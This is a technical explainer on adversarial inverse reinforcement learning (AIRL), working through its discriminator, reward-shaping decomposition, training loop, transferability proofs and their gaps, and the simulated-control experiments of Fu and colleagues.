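E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

which is the entropy-regularised objective of the maximum causal entropy model with f as the reward. The entropy bonus thus comes from the discriminator's formula. Gleave and Toyer note that the expression is also the sum of two standard objectives for generators, log D and −log(1 − D).

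In their background section, Fu and colleagues give the policy's reward as log(1 − D) − log D. This has the wrong sign and would reward the policy for behaving unlike the demonstrator. Their algorithm and appendix use the correct sign, log D − log(1 − D). Finn and colleagues correctly use log(1 − D) − log D as a loss to minimise, which may be where the error came from.

Suppose a state has two actions, which the demonstrator chooses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the demonstrator and the policy visit the state equally often. The ideal f is then (log 0.8, log 0.2) = (−0.223, −1.609), however the policy chooses between the actions.

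| Policy π | Discriminator output D | Policy reward f − log π | Average reward under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.615, 0.286) | (0.470, −0.916) | −0.223 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.533, 0.400) | (0.134, −0.405) | −0.028 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.500, 0.500) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.471, 0.667) | (−0.118, 0.693) | −0.037 |

The reward for the first action is higher when the policy takes it too rarely and lower when the policy takes it too often. The average reward is highest, at zero, when the policy matches the demonstrator. At that point the policy reward is zero for every action, but f is still 1.386 higher for the first action.

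An ideal unstructured classifier would output exactly the same values of D, but its network would have to store the whole log-odds, which are zero at the end of training, while AIRL's network stores only f.

The table also shows why the policy should change only a little before the training loop recomputes the reward. If the policy fully maximised the fixed rewards of 0.470 and −0.916, it would take the first action every time. A small step from (0.5, 0.5) moves the policy in the right direction, and the recomputed reward then favours the first action less strongly.

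### How the classifier follows the likelihood gradient

Training the discriminator to classify better moves the parameters of f in the direction

E_D[ (1 − D)∇f ] − E_π[ D∇f ],

where E_D averages over demonstrated transitions and E_π over the policy's. The score rises on the demonstrator's transitions, mostly where D was too low, and falls on the policy's, mostly where D was too high. The likelihood gradient instead subtracts the model's average of ∇f from the demonstrator's, with no weights. To compare them, we can regroup the terms as

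E_D[ ∇f ] − E_μ[ 2D∇f ],

where μ is an equal mixture of demonstrated and generated transitions. The first term now matches. In the second, the factor

2D = exp f(s, a) / ( ½ exp f(s, a) + ½ π(a|s) )

works as an importance weight. It converts the average over the mixture into an estimate of the average over transitions whose states are as frequent as under the current policy and whose actions have probability exp f(s, a). Mixing in the demonstrations keeps this estimate from becoming too noisy early in training, when the policy rarely does what the demonstrator does.

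Fu and colleagues show that the two gradients agree when the policy is optimal for the current f and these weighted transitions are therefore the ones the model predicts. AIRL only partially improves the policy between updates of f, so the gradients agree only approximately during training.

Training settles only when exp f gives valid action probabilities, which is a stricter condition than the policy being optimal for f. Consider a task with a single choice, where f is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The soft-optimal policy is (0.731, 0.269), and if the demonstrator follows the same policy, the likelihood gradient is zero. However, D is 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.731) = 0.788 for the first action and 1 / 1.269 = 0.788 for the second. The discriminator therefore assigns each transition a 79% probability of coming from the demonstrator when the correct value is 50%. Training lowers f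 until it reaches (−0.313, −1.313), the logarithms of the action probabilities.

The amount subtracted here, 1.313, is the soft value V of the state. In the trajectory version, the single constant Z provided this correction. For single steps, the correction varies by state, so f can't be a plain reward unless something else supplies the correction.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's final discriminator supplies the correction through a second learned function. It takes the next state s' as an additional input:

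D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / ( exp f(s, a, s') + π(a|s) ),

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the candidate reward, and h has the same role as the potential in potential shaping. With deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, the demonstrator's soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where r is the reward and V is the soft value. This has the same form as f, so f equals the advantage when g = r and h = V. With random transitions, f estimates the advantage from a single sampled next state.

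In the original maze, V is 14.602 at S, 15.931 at B and 16.931 at G, which gives:

| Transition | g | γh(s') − h(s) | f | exp f, the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to B | 0 | −0.264 | −0.264 | 0.768 |
| S to S, into the wall | 0 | −1.460 | −1.460 | 0.232 |
| B to G, by either action | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| G to G, by either action | 1 | −1.693 | −0.693 | 0.500 |

f has the same value for a step at the goal as for a step from B, because the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability in both places. Only g shows that the reward is at G. Other pairs of g and h can produce the same f, and Fu and colleagues' proof that g must equal the reward, up to a constant, holds only under certain conditions on the dynamics.

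The reward function can also take the action as an input, as g(s, a). This gives the discriminator more freedom, which is useful for someone who wants only the policy. However, g can then include shaping, and the classification loss does not penalize this.

A state-only g has its own weakness before training finishes, because it can absorb all of the extra term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which depends only on the state. With h equal to V and a policy that picks either action at S with equal probability, the ideal g would be −0.36 at S, 0.07 at B and 1.07 at G. This distortion is small, but a state that the demonstrator visits 100 times as often as the policy would get an extra 4.6, far more than the true reward at G. If training stops before the policy matches the demonstrator, g partly reflects which states the policy had not yet learned to reach.

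### The training loop

Fu and colleagues start with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, then repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to separate the demonstrator's transitions from the policy's, with the policy's action probabilities entering as known numbers.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the recorded transitions.
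4. Improve the policy on this reward with any policy optimisation method.

For the small tabular problem, the policy step is soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equations. For the simulated robots and the point mass, Fu and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy changes in each update. Ho and Ermon chose the same optimiser for GAIL because policy gradient estimates are noisy and a large step in the wrong direction could ruin the policy.

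In the continuous tasks, g is linear in its inputs and h is a two-layer neural network. A linear g can represent a reward that rises with forward speed, but not one that peaks halfway along the range of an input. It also leaves most of the flexibility to h, which may help keep shaping out of the reward. The policy is another two-layer network, with 32 units, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. Each policy update uses 10,000 steps of experience for the three simulated walking and swimming robots, and 2,000 for a pendulum. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search.

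The AIRL paper also reports an entropy weight of 0.1 for the three robots and 1.0 for the point mass, but doesn't explain how it combines with the −log π already in the policy reward. If it is an additional bonus, the policy ends up more random than the demonstrator, and the discriminator's output doesn't settle at 1/2. In the two-action state above, an extra weight of 0.1 would move the final policy from (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.78, 0.22), and a weight of 1.0 would move it to about (0.67, 0.33).

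### Rewards that forget

The discriminator is trained on demonstrations and samples from the policy, so its training data changes as the policy improves. Suppose an untrained walking robot keeps falling over. The discriminator soon gives falls a low score, and the policy learns to avoid them. Neither the demonstrations nor the new samples then contain falls, so no training example keeps that score low. Because the same parameters produce every score, updates that improve the classification of walking can also raise the score for falling.

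The current policy won't suffer, since it no longer comes near a fall. The problem appears when someone uses the finished reward to train a new policy, which begins by falling. Fu and colleagues say the reward is "forgetting" the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. A reward meant for a changed environment has to work for an untrained policy like this one.

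To help the discriminator remember the policy's earlier mistakes, AIRL keeps samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples. This only delays forgetting, because mistakes that the policy stopped making more than 20 iterations ago are no longer in the data.

Keeping old samples also changes which policy probability belongs in the formula. Finn and colleagues mention that robotics researchers typically keep old samples because collecting new ones is expensive, and that the right density is then a mixture over the past policies. In the two-action state again, if the current policy has reached (0.8, 0.2) while the retained samples average (0.6, 0.4), the ideal f is still (−0.223, −1.609) when the formula uses the mixture's probabilities. Using the current policy's probabilities instead changes f to (0.065, −2.303) and increases the first action's apparent advantage from 1.39 to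 2.37. Fu and colleagues don't specify which probabilities they used.

### Which quantity to keep

Three quantities could serve as the learned reward after training. The policy's training signal, f − log π, is the worst choice because it approaches zero as training succeeds. Any nonzero values that remain reflect how the final policy differed from the demonstrator.

The score f retains the demonstrator's preferences, but whether it is useful in a changed environment depends on its inputs. The single-step version without g and h, f(s, a), fails in the altered maze, as any shaped state-action reward does. It gives a higher return for pushing left against the wall forever (−2.64) than for going right through the new opening to G (−7.70).

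The structured version f(s, a, s') with a state-only g behaves differently because it scores the transition that actually happens. Pushing against the wall is now a step from S to S, which earns −1.460 each time and −14.6 in total. Going through the opening to G earns −6.50. In theory, this f is g with potential shaping added, so it has the same optimal policies as g under any dynamics.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless keep g alone for transfer. The function h estimates how valuable each state was in the original environment, so it can steer a new policy towards a route that no longer exists. Its estimates are also unreliable in states that nobody visited. In the original environment, h might speed up learning. Someone who needs only the demonstrator's behaviour in that environment can use the trained policy without either function.

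### A current implementation

The open-source Python library `imitation` follows the same design. Its *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* documentation defines the discriminator's log-odds as the learned reward minus log π. The library provides one reward for training the policy and another, without the shaping, for use afterwards. A user who wants a reward that transfers must still ensure that the unshaped network receives only the state.

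By default, the library trains the discriminator only on the most recent batch of policy samples, so it doesn't guard against forgetting unless the user enlarges the buffer. According to the documentation, the demonstrator must also be stochastic. This is probably because the formula's ideal f for an action the demonstrator never takes is log 0, which is minus infinity, so training will keep pushing the score down. In the library's example of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner gets 60 demonstrations and needs about two million steps of practice to match the demonstrator.

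The same example sets the policy optimiser's own entropy weight to zero. This is consistent with AIRL if the training reward includes −log π, but imitation's documentation doesn't specify whether it does. If the reward omits this term, the policy maximises f alone. In the two-action state, it would then always take the first action, since 0.8 is larger than 0.2, and would never match the demonstrator.

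Episodes of varying length cause a subtler problem. Gleave and Toyer explain that many implementations stop counting rewards when an episode ends, which in effect gives the finished state a reward of zero. The policy then does best by ending the episode quickly if the reward at every step is negative, or by surviving if it is always positive. GAIL's reward, −log D, is always positive, whereas AIRL's f is never positive at equilibrium when the actions are discrete, because it is the logarithm of a probability. AIRL's loss leaves out everything after the end of an episode, so it can't learn a suitable reward for the finished state.

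This can make a poor reward look good. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that giving the same positive reward at every step is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length, and the imitation library stops with an error when it detects varying lengths, unless the user overrides the check.

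## Proofs of when the recovered reward transfers

Fu and colleagues justify keeping only g with theorems about an idealised AIRL trained to its exact optimum. Even small environments can violate the theorems' assumptions.

### A reward that survives changed dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a ground-truth reward and a set of dynamics if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. "Optimal" here means soft-optimal, so the two policies must match in the probability of every action.

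Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics considered. The table that gives 6.1 for pressing left at S is disentangled with respect to the original maze alone, but not with respect to a set that includes the maze with the wall moved. Adding a constant to the ground-truth reward is harmless under all dynamics, provided the agent can't influence how long the task lasts. Doubling the reward fails the definition because a soft-optimal agent makes fewer mistakes when rewards are larger, although the doubled reward would do just as well for most practical purposes. Fu and colleagues mention relaxing the definition to allow some loss of performance as a possibility, but leave that to future work.

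### Why the reward should depend only on the state

According to one theorem, if the ground-truth reward depends only on the state, then any learned reward that is disentangled with respect to it under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues argue this from an undiscounted example with three states, S, A and B. Action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent can only return to S from A or B.

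| Move | Ground-truth reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action a | 0 | +1 |
| A back to S | +1 | 0 |
| S to B, by action b | 0 | −1 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 |

The learned reward is the ground-truth reward plus potential-based shaping, with potentials of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B. Under both rewards, a round trip through A earns +1 and a round trip through B earns −1, so pressing a is better. If the transitions are swapped so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the learned reward for pressing a is still +1. The agent therefore keeps visiting B and gets a ground-truth reward of −1 on every trip.

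When the ground-truth reward depends only on the state, no learned reward that depends on the action can transfer to all dynamics. If every action leaves the agent where it is, all actions are equally good under the ground-truth reward, and a soft-optimal agent chooses each with equal probability. A learned reward r'(s, a) produces the same policy only if it is equal for all actions in each state, which makes it state-only.

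Fu and colleagues state the theorem too broadly by including rewards that also depend on the next state. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet it has the same optimal policies as r(s) under any dynamics. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on states and actions, because these build in the old dynamics.

Conversely, Fu and colleagues claim that a state-only learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the ground-truth reward is also state-only and the learned reward produces the demonstrator's policy in just one environment that meets the decomposability condition.

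### Splitting the advantage into reward and value

The central result for AIRL is that g equals the ground-truth reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value function V plus a constant. The proof assumes that the ground-truth reward and g depend only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and that training has reached its exact optimum.

Decomposability requires every pair of states to be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

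At the optimum, f equals the demonstrator's soft advantage, so for every possible step from s to s',

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Write δ = g − r for the error in the reward and Δ = h − V for the error in the value. Subtracting the right-hand side leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0.

Hold s fixed and compare two states, x and y, that can both follow it. The first two terms are the same in both cases, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Linked states therefore share the same value error, and since all states are linked, Δ is some constant k everywhere. Putting k back into the equation gives δ(s) = k − γk, so

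h(s) = V(s) + k and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k.

Fu and colleagues write the two constants as if they were unrelated. Kang derives the relation given above, in which raising h by k raises g by k(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an h that is too high by 10 goes with a g that is too high by 1 in every state. Only differences in g between states are therefore informative about the demonstrator, and a positive g does not mean that the demonstrator likes a state.

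The proof for a general state-only reward uses the same algebra, with Δ replaced by the difference between the two rewards' value functions.

### When states share no predecessor

The three-place maze fails the decomposability condition. S can lead to S or B, which links those two, but B and G each lead only to G, so G is not linked to either. The proof shows that Δ is equal at S and B but does not constrain Δ(G).

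Setting Δ(G) to −10 and the other errors to zero gives a g of 0 at S, 9 at B and 0 at G. The score f is the same as with the true reward. From B it is 9 + 0.9 × 6.931 − 15.931 = −0.693, and at G it is 0 + 0.9 × 6.931 − 6.931 = −0.693. A single reward of 9 at B has the same discounted value as 1 per step at G forever, and in this maze any agent that reaches B must go on to G, so perfect training on unlimited demonstrations could return either reward.

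Sliding the wall does no harm, because the point still has to pass through B. But if a later version of the maze lets the point wait at B, a policy that maximises this g will stay there, collecting 9 at each step, and never reach the goal. If the original maze had allowed waiting at B, B could have led to both B and G, and every state would have been linked.

Gleave and Toyer describe a more common kind of failure. In a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell, all the successors of any given cell have the same colour, so no white cell is linked to a black one. Two states that always lead to each other are not linked either.

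If the states in one group, A, have a potential of 0 and those in the other, B, have a potential of 1, then with γ = 0.9 the shaping term adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to every reward in A and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 to every reward in B. These additions depend only on the state, so restricting g to states doesn't exclude them. As long as the agent has to alternate between the groups, their discounted sum is 0 from a start in A and −1 from a start in B, whatever the agent does.

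Suppose the ground-truth reward is 0 in A and 0.5 in B, so the learned reward is 0.9 in A and −0.5 in B. If new dynamics let the agent stay put, then under the ground truth, staying in A forever is worth 0 and staying in B forever is worth 5. Under the learned reward, those values are 9 and −5, so an agent that optimizes it will stay in A even though B is better under the ground truth.

Anyone who controls the training environment can easily fix this by adding an action that stays in place, as Fu and colleagues suggest for environments where every state can reach every other. In the checkerboard, one cell with such an action is enough to link the two colours. A grid already has many such cells if bumping into the edge leaves the agent where it was. The fix does not work if every action burns exactly one unit of fuel and the state includes the fuel gauge, because states with different amounts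 of fuel then never share a predecessor, and g can contain an arbitrary bonus for each fuel level.

Kang adds a requirement about coverage. A state that the agent can never re-enter, such as a starting position it has to leave, is not the successor of any state, so the equations leave its h, and therefore its g, undetermined. This matters only if the new dynamics allow the agent to return to it.

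Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but they don't prove it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks such as Atari games or simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine.

### Random transitions

The proof also assumes that each action has a single outcome. At the optimum, f equals the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, which doesn't depend on the next state s'. But f includes the term γh(s'), which does, so f generally can't reach the exact optimum when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer point out that when two actions can lead to the same next state but have different advantages, no function of s and s' can equal both.

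A small example shows the size of the effect. From a state s, one action leads to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1, and another action has these probabilities reversed. The true reward is 1 higher at x than at y, and both states lead to the same next state. With γ = 0.9, the soft-optimal demonstrator takes the better action 67% of the time. If the discriminator has a separate entry of g and h for every state, then at the point where neither the discriminator nor the policy can improve, the learned reward is only about 0.76 higher at x than at y, and the policy takes the better action 63% of the time. The demonstrator sometimes reaches y when aiming for x, which weakens the evidence about its aim, so AIRL underestimates the difference in reward and doesn't quite match the demonstrator's behaviour.

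According to Kang, a variant of AIRL by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces h(s') with its average over the next states predicted by a learned dynamics model. This removes the mismatch, except for errors in the learned model, but the reward may still be ambiguous. When transitions are random, the equations require only that every action in a state lead to the same *average* value error, so the errors of individual next states can differ.

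This gap affects Fu and colleagues' claim that a state-only reward learned in one decomposable environment transfers everywhere, because they don't restrict the claim to deterministic dynamics. Their proof concludes that all successors of a state must have the same potential, which follows only if each action has one outcome. A two-state environment from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) is a counterexample. Every action in either state leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 with probability 0.25. The two states share a predecessor, so the environment is decomposable. But the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, so a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses all actions with equal probability, whatever its state-only reward. A reward of 1 in state 1 therefore explains its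 behaviour as well as a reward of −1 there. Gleave and Toyer state the theorem only for deterministic dynamics, which avoids the problem.

For random dynamics, Kang instead requires that if a function of the state has the same expected next value for all actions in every state, the function must be constant. Actions with different effects are not enough, because two different distributions over next states can still give a non-constant function the same average.

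### An argument from random matrices

Several researchers have blamed AIRL's poor transfer in some experiments on the decomposability condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that the condition is needlessly strict. They average the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's actions to get a matrix P of the probabilities of moving between states. They argue that, as γ approaches 1, the reward transfers if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This is the highest rank P − I can have, because each row of P sums to 1.

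Since the true P is usually unknown, they treat it as random, drawing each row uniformly from all possible probability distributions over the states. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0, while all the others are within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this. The result also holds with a limited number of obstacles, which they represent by setting some entries to zero. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that the problem is the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it.

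The rank condition doesn't guarantee transfer, though the result about random matrices may well be correct. Two states that always lead to each other satisfy the condition, and so does the two-state environment where actions make no difference, yet in both the reward remains ambiguous. In general, the rank falls below |S| − 1 only if the states include two or more separate regions that the agent can never leave, so nearly every environment satisfies the condition. The error in the proof is in how it solves (γP − I)f = b, where f is the potential and b is the difference between the learned and true rewards. It uses the solution for b = 0, which assumes what it is meant to prove. The proof also averages over actions, which removes the differences between actions that identify the reward.

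The random model is also unrealistic because it lets the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot or a point in a maze moves only to nearby states. For an agent that steps left or right at random around a ring of 900 states, the smallest nonzero singular value of P − I is about 0.00002, far below 1.

A similar argument works if we keep the actions separate. Let P_a and P_b be the transition matrices for two actions. Kang's condition holds if P_a − P_b has rank |S| − 1, which happens with probability 1 when the two matrices are drawn independently at random. Such random dynamics would therefore make a state-only reward identifiable in principle. AIRL's discriminator would still be unable to represent the exact optimum, and the rank argument has no bearing on whether a different policy optimiser improves AIRL's results.

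### Rewards for actions, and anchor actions

Many real objectives depend on the agent's actions as well as its state. For example, walking uphill takes effort, and a shopper pays for each purchase. A state-only g can represent this effort or payment only as a property of states.

Suppose two rooms, x and y, are equally good and lead to the same place afterwards, but the action that leads to y takes extra effort, which reduces the reward by 1. The demonstrator's log-probability is then 1 higher for the action that leads to x. The discriminator can reproduce this only if γ(h(x) − h(y)) = 1, so with γ = 0.9, g must be 1.11 higher at x than at y. The fit is perfect, so the training loss doesn't reveal the problem. If a lift later makes y as easy to reach as x, an agent trained on g will still avoid y.

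Letting g depend on the action brings back the full ambiguity. Kang shows that under deterministic dynamics, for any h, some g(s, a) reproduces the demonstrator's log-probabilities exactly. One solution is h = 0 and g = log π, which records only how often the demonstrator takes each action.

Economists resolve the ambiguity differently. They assume that in every state there is one action, the *anchor action*, whose reward is already known. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the model takes the price of a new engine as given. Kang presents a theorem of Magnac and Thesmar from 2002 showing that this is enough. Write a₀ for the anchor action in state s. Since Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action becomes

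V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

If we know the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics, V is the only unknown, and the equation has exactly one solution for the same reason the soft Bellman equations do. From V we get Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every other action, and then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s') | s, a]. The theorem allows random transitions and rewards that depend on actions, and it requires no links between states. But the analyst has to know or estimate the dynamics, which AIRL does not require.

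Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since any behaviour is compatible with some reward that is zero for the anchor action. This is true as long as the dynamics stay the same, but transfer requires the anchor's reward to be correct. If the anchor in the original maze is going right, its true reward is 0 at S and B and 1 at G, and with these values the theorem recovers the ground truth. If we instead set the anchor's reward to 0 everywhere, V is 6.931 for both B and G and 14.602 for S, and the recovered reward is 8.1 for pressing left at S and 0 for everything else. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, but after the wall is moved it keeps the point pushing left at S forever.

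When the dynamics are deterministic, AIRL at its optimum provides the log-probabilities the theorem requires, so one can combine the two methods. Some work on economic data does this.

### From the exact optimum to a trained network

All of these proofs describe the exact optimum. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL is not guaranteed in general to converge to it, and that f may never be the advantage of any reward during training. A practitioner can't easily check whether AIRL has converged or whether f is an advantage. A discriminator output near 1/2 could mean that the policy matches the demonstrator, or only that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart.

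An approximate optimum may be much less informative than an exact one, because errors can accumulate along the chains that link states. If f is within ε of the true advantage on every transition, the same proof allows two states that share a predecessor to differ in Δ by up to 2ε/γ, and each further link can add up to 2ε/γ more.

On a checkerboard where only one cell allows the agent to stay put, two adjacent cells can each be about 20 links from that cell. The chain connecting them runs to the special cell and back, which takes about 41 links. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, meaning that every action probability is right to within about 1%, the two cells' value errors can differ by about 0.9. This is nearly the full gap of 1 between the two values of the harmful potential described above. An environment that barely meets the condition can therefore be almost as ambiguous in practice as one that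 fails it.

The demonstrations also contain more evidence for some links than for others. The proof compares two successors of the same state, so it depends on the actions that the demonstrator takes less often, and skilled demonstrators provide less evidence about those actions. For example, a maze demonstrator with a reward of 5 at G hits the wall on 0.9% of its attempts, so fifty recordings have a 64% chance of containing no bump.

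In a task with continuous states, no finite dataset visits every state. In the unvisited states, the value of g depends on how the network generalises, which none of the theorems address. Changed dynamics are likely to lead the agent into those states, as when a robot with a damaged leg moves into postures that appear in no demonstration. Even a perfect g guarantees only that the right policy is optimal in the new environment, not that reinforcement learning will find it.

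### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can narrow down the reward if the demonstrator has the same reward in both. Demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only up to shaping under that environment's dynamics, so combining the two leaves only the changes that count as shaping in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a rank condition, due to Rolland and colleagues, that holds exactly when adding a constant is the only such change. The condition requires neither a state-only reward nor deterministic dynamics.

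Demonstrations from both versions of the maze, for example, rule out the reward table that gives 6.1 for pressing left, since it mispredicts behaviour once the wall has moved. They don't settle whether the point's reward is 9 at B or 1 per step at G, because moving the wall doesn't change the maze beyond it. The environments have to differ where the ambiguity lies, so a third set of demonstrations, from a maze that allows waiting at B, would settle the question.

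The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it isn't enough when the policies are estimated from finite data. The earlier two-state environment, where every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, can illustrate this with a true reward of 1 in state 1. In a second environment, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any positive β. Yet the opposite of the true reward explains the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly, with a loss that shrinks as β does.

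In a third environment, an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or to move to state 1, where it then remains. The policy for the true reward moves with probability 0.79 at each step, and the policy for the reversed reward with probability 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, the reversed reward loses 4.81 out of an achievable total of about 16.2, counting both reward and entropy. (The published formula for this environment has the two states the other way round, which would give a loss of about 1.1; the published loss of 4.81 fits the version described here.)

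Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The reward changes that can't be detected in an environment form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a plane, and *principal angles* measure how far two subspaces point in different directions. Similarly, two compass bearings fix a ship's position if they aren't parallel, but if they are nearly parallel, a slight error in either moves the calculated position a long way.

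They also relax the definition of transfer, as Fu and colleagues had suggested. A reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε of the true objective under each of them. They prove that a reward for which two demonstrators are both nearly optimal is ε-transferable to any dynamics if the demonstrators' environments differ enough, and that one demonstrator is enough if the dynamics change only slightly. Sliding the maze wall does not count as a slight change, since it changes transition probabilities from 0 to 1. They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward for which all K demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to K²/ε̂². Their analysis assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, and that a reliable method exists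 for solving the ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

These results assume that the environments are chosen in advance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose them. This makes sense when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, as in a robotics laboratory that can vary the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for each recording.

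The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. Then, in each round, it calculates how strongly the optimal policy in each environment would respond to changes in the weights. It requests demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about the weights still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly as 1/n. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the proven bound on the length of the first phase does. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and departures from this add an error proportional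 to the demonstrator's loss.

The same rate applies to environments outside the available set, up to a bias that no number of demonstrations can remove. A learner that can only slide the maze wall back and forth has this bias because it cannot determine whether the point was heading for B or G.

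## Experiments in simulated control tasks

The proofs assume that training reaches an exact optimum, which no real training run can guarantee. Fu and colleagues ran simulations to test whether a state-only reward still transfers after ordinary training. In each simulation, they trained a demonstrator on the ground-truth reward, hid that reward from AIRL, and then used it only to score the results.

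### Random problems with 16 states

The smallest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The agent starts in state 1 and gets a reward of 1 for each action it takes in state 0 and no reward in other states. The problems are small enough to represent in tables, so a weak policy optimiser or a neural network's predictions for unvisited states cannot distort the result.

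When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the ground-truth reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward that resembled the demonstrator's advantages. Fu and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

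This result is slightly stronger than the theory guarantees. Randomly drawn transition probabilities presumably give each action several possible outcomes, so AIRL's discriminator can't reach its exact optimum. In the earlier example with two uncertain actions, AIRL learned a reward difference of 0.76 instead of 1. Fu and colleagues compare the rewards in a colour chart without an error measure, so a moderate error could go unnoticed. Such an error would also do little harm here, because only one state has a reward, and shrinking that reward doesn't change the best way to reach it.

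### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran two larger tests with continuous states and actions. The first used the maze with the movable wall, and after training they moved the wall's opening to the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and then they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the mean ground-truth score over five runs in the altered environment. The "trajectory-based" method uses the discriminator of Finn and colleagues.

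| What the new environment receives | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory-based, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Ground-truth reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

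In the maze, a policy trained on the state-only reward closed about 98% of the gap between the transferred GAIL policy and a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. A policy trained on the state-action reward did slightly worse than the transferred policy because it kept moving the point along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The ant result is weaker than the maze result. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, unlike the intact ant, which runs sideways. None of the other methods moved it forward. But its score with the learned reward was only about 41% of its score with the true reward, or about half if the transferred GAIL policy's score is taken as zero. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, but this is accurate only for the maze.

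The linear g may also have helped, since it suits a reward for forward speed. Tasks with rewards that a linear function fits less well could be harder.

### Imitation in an unchanged environment

To test imitation, Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations and scored the learned policy in the environment where it had trained. They acknowledge that this amounts to testing on the training set, but earlier work had used the same set-up.

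| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| Trajectory-based | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

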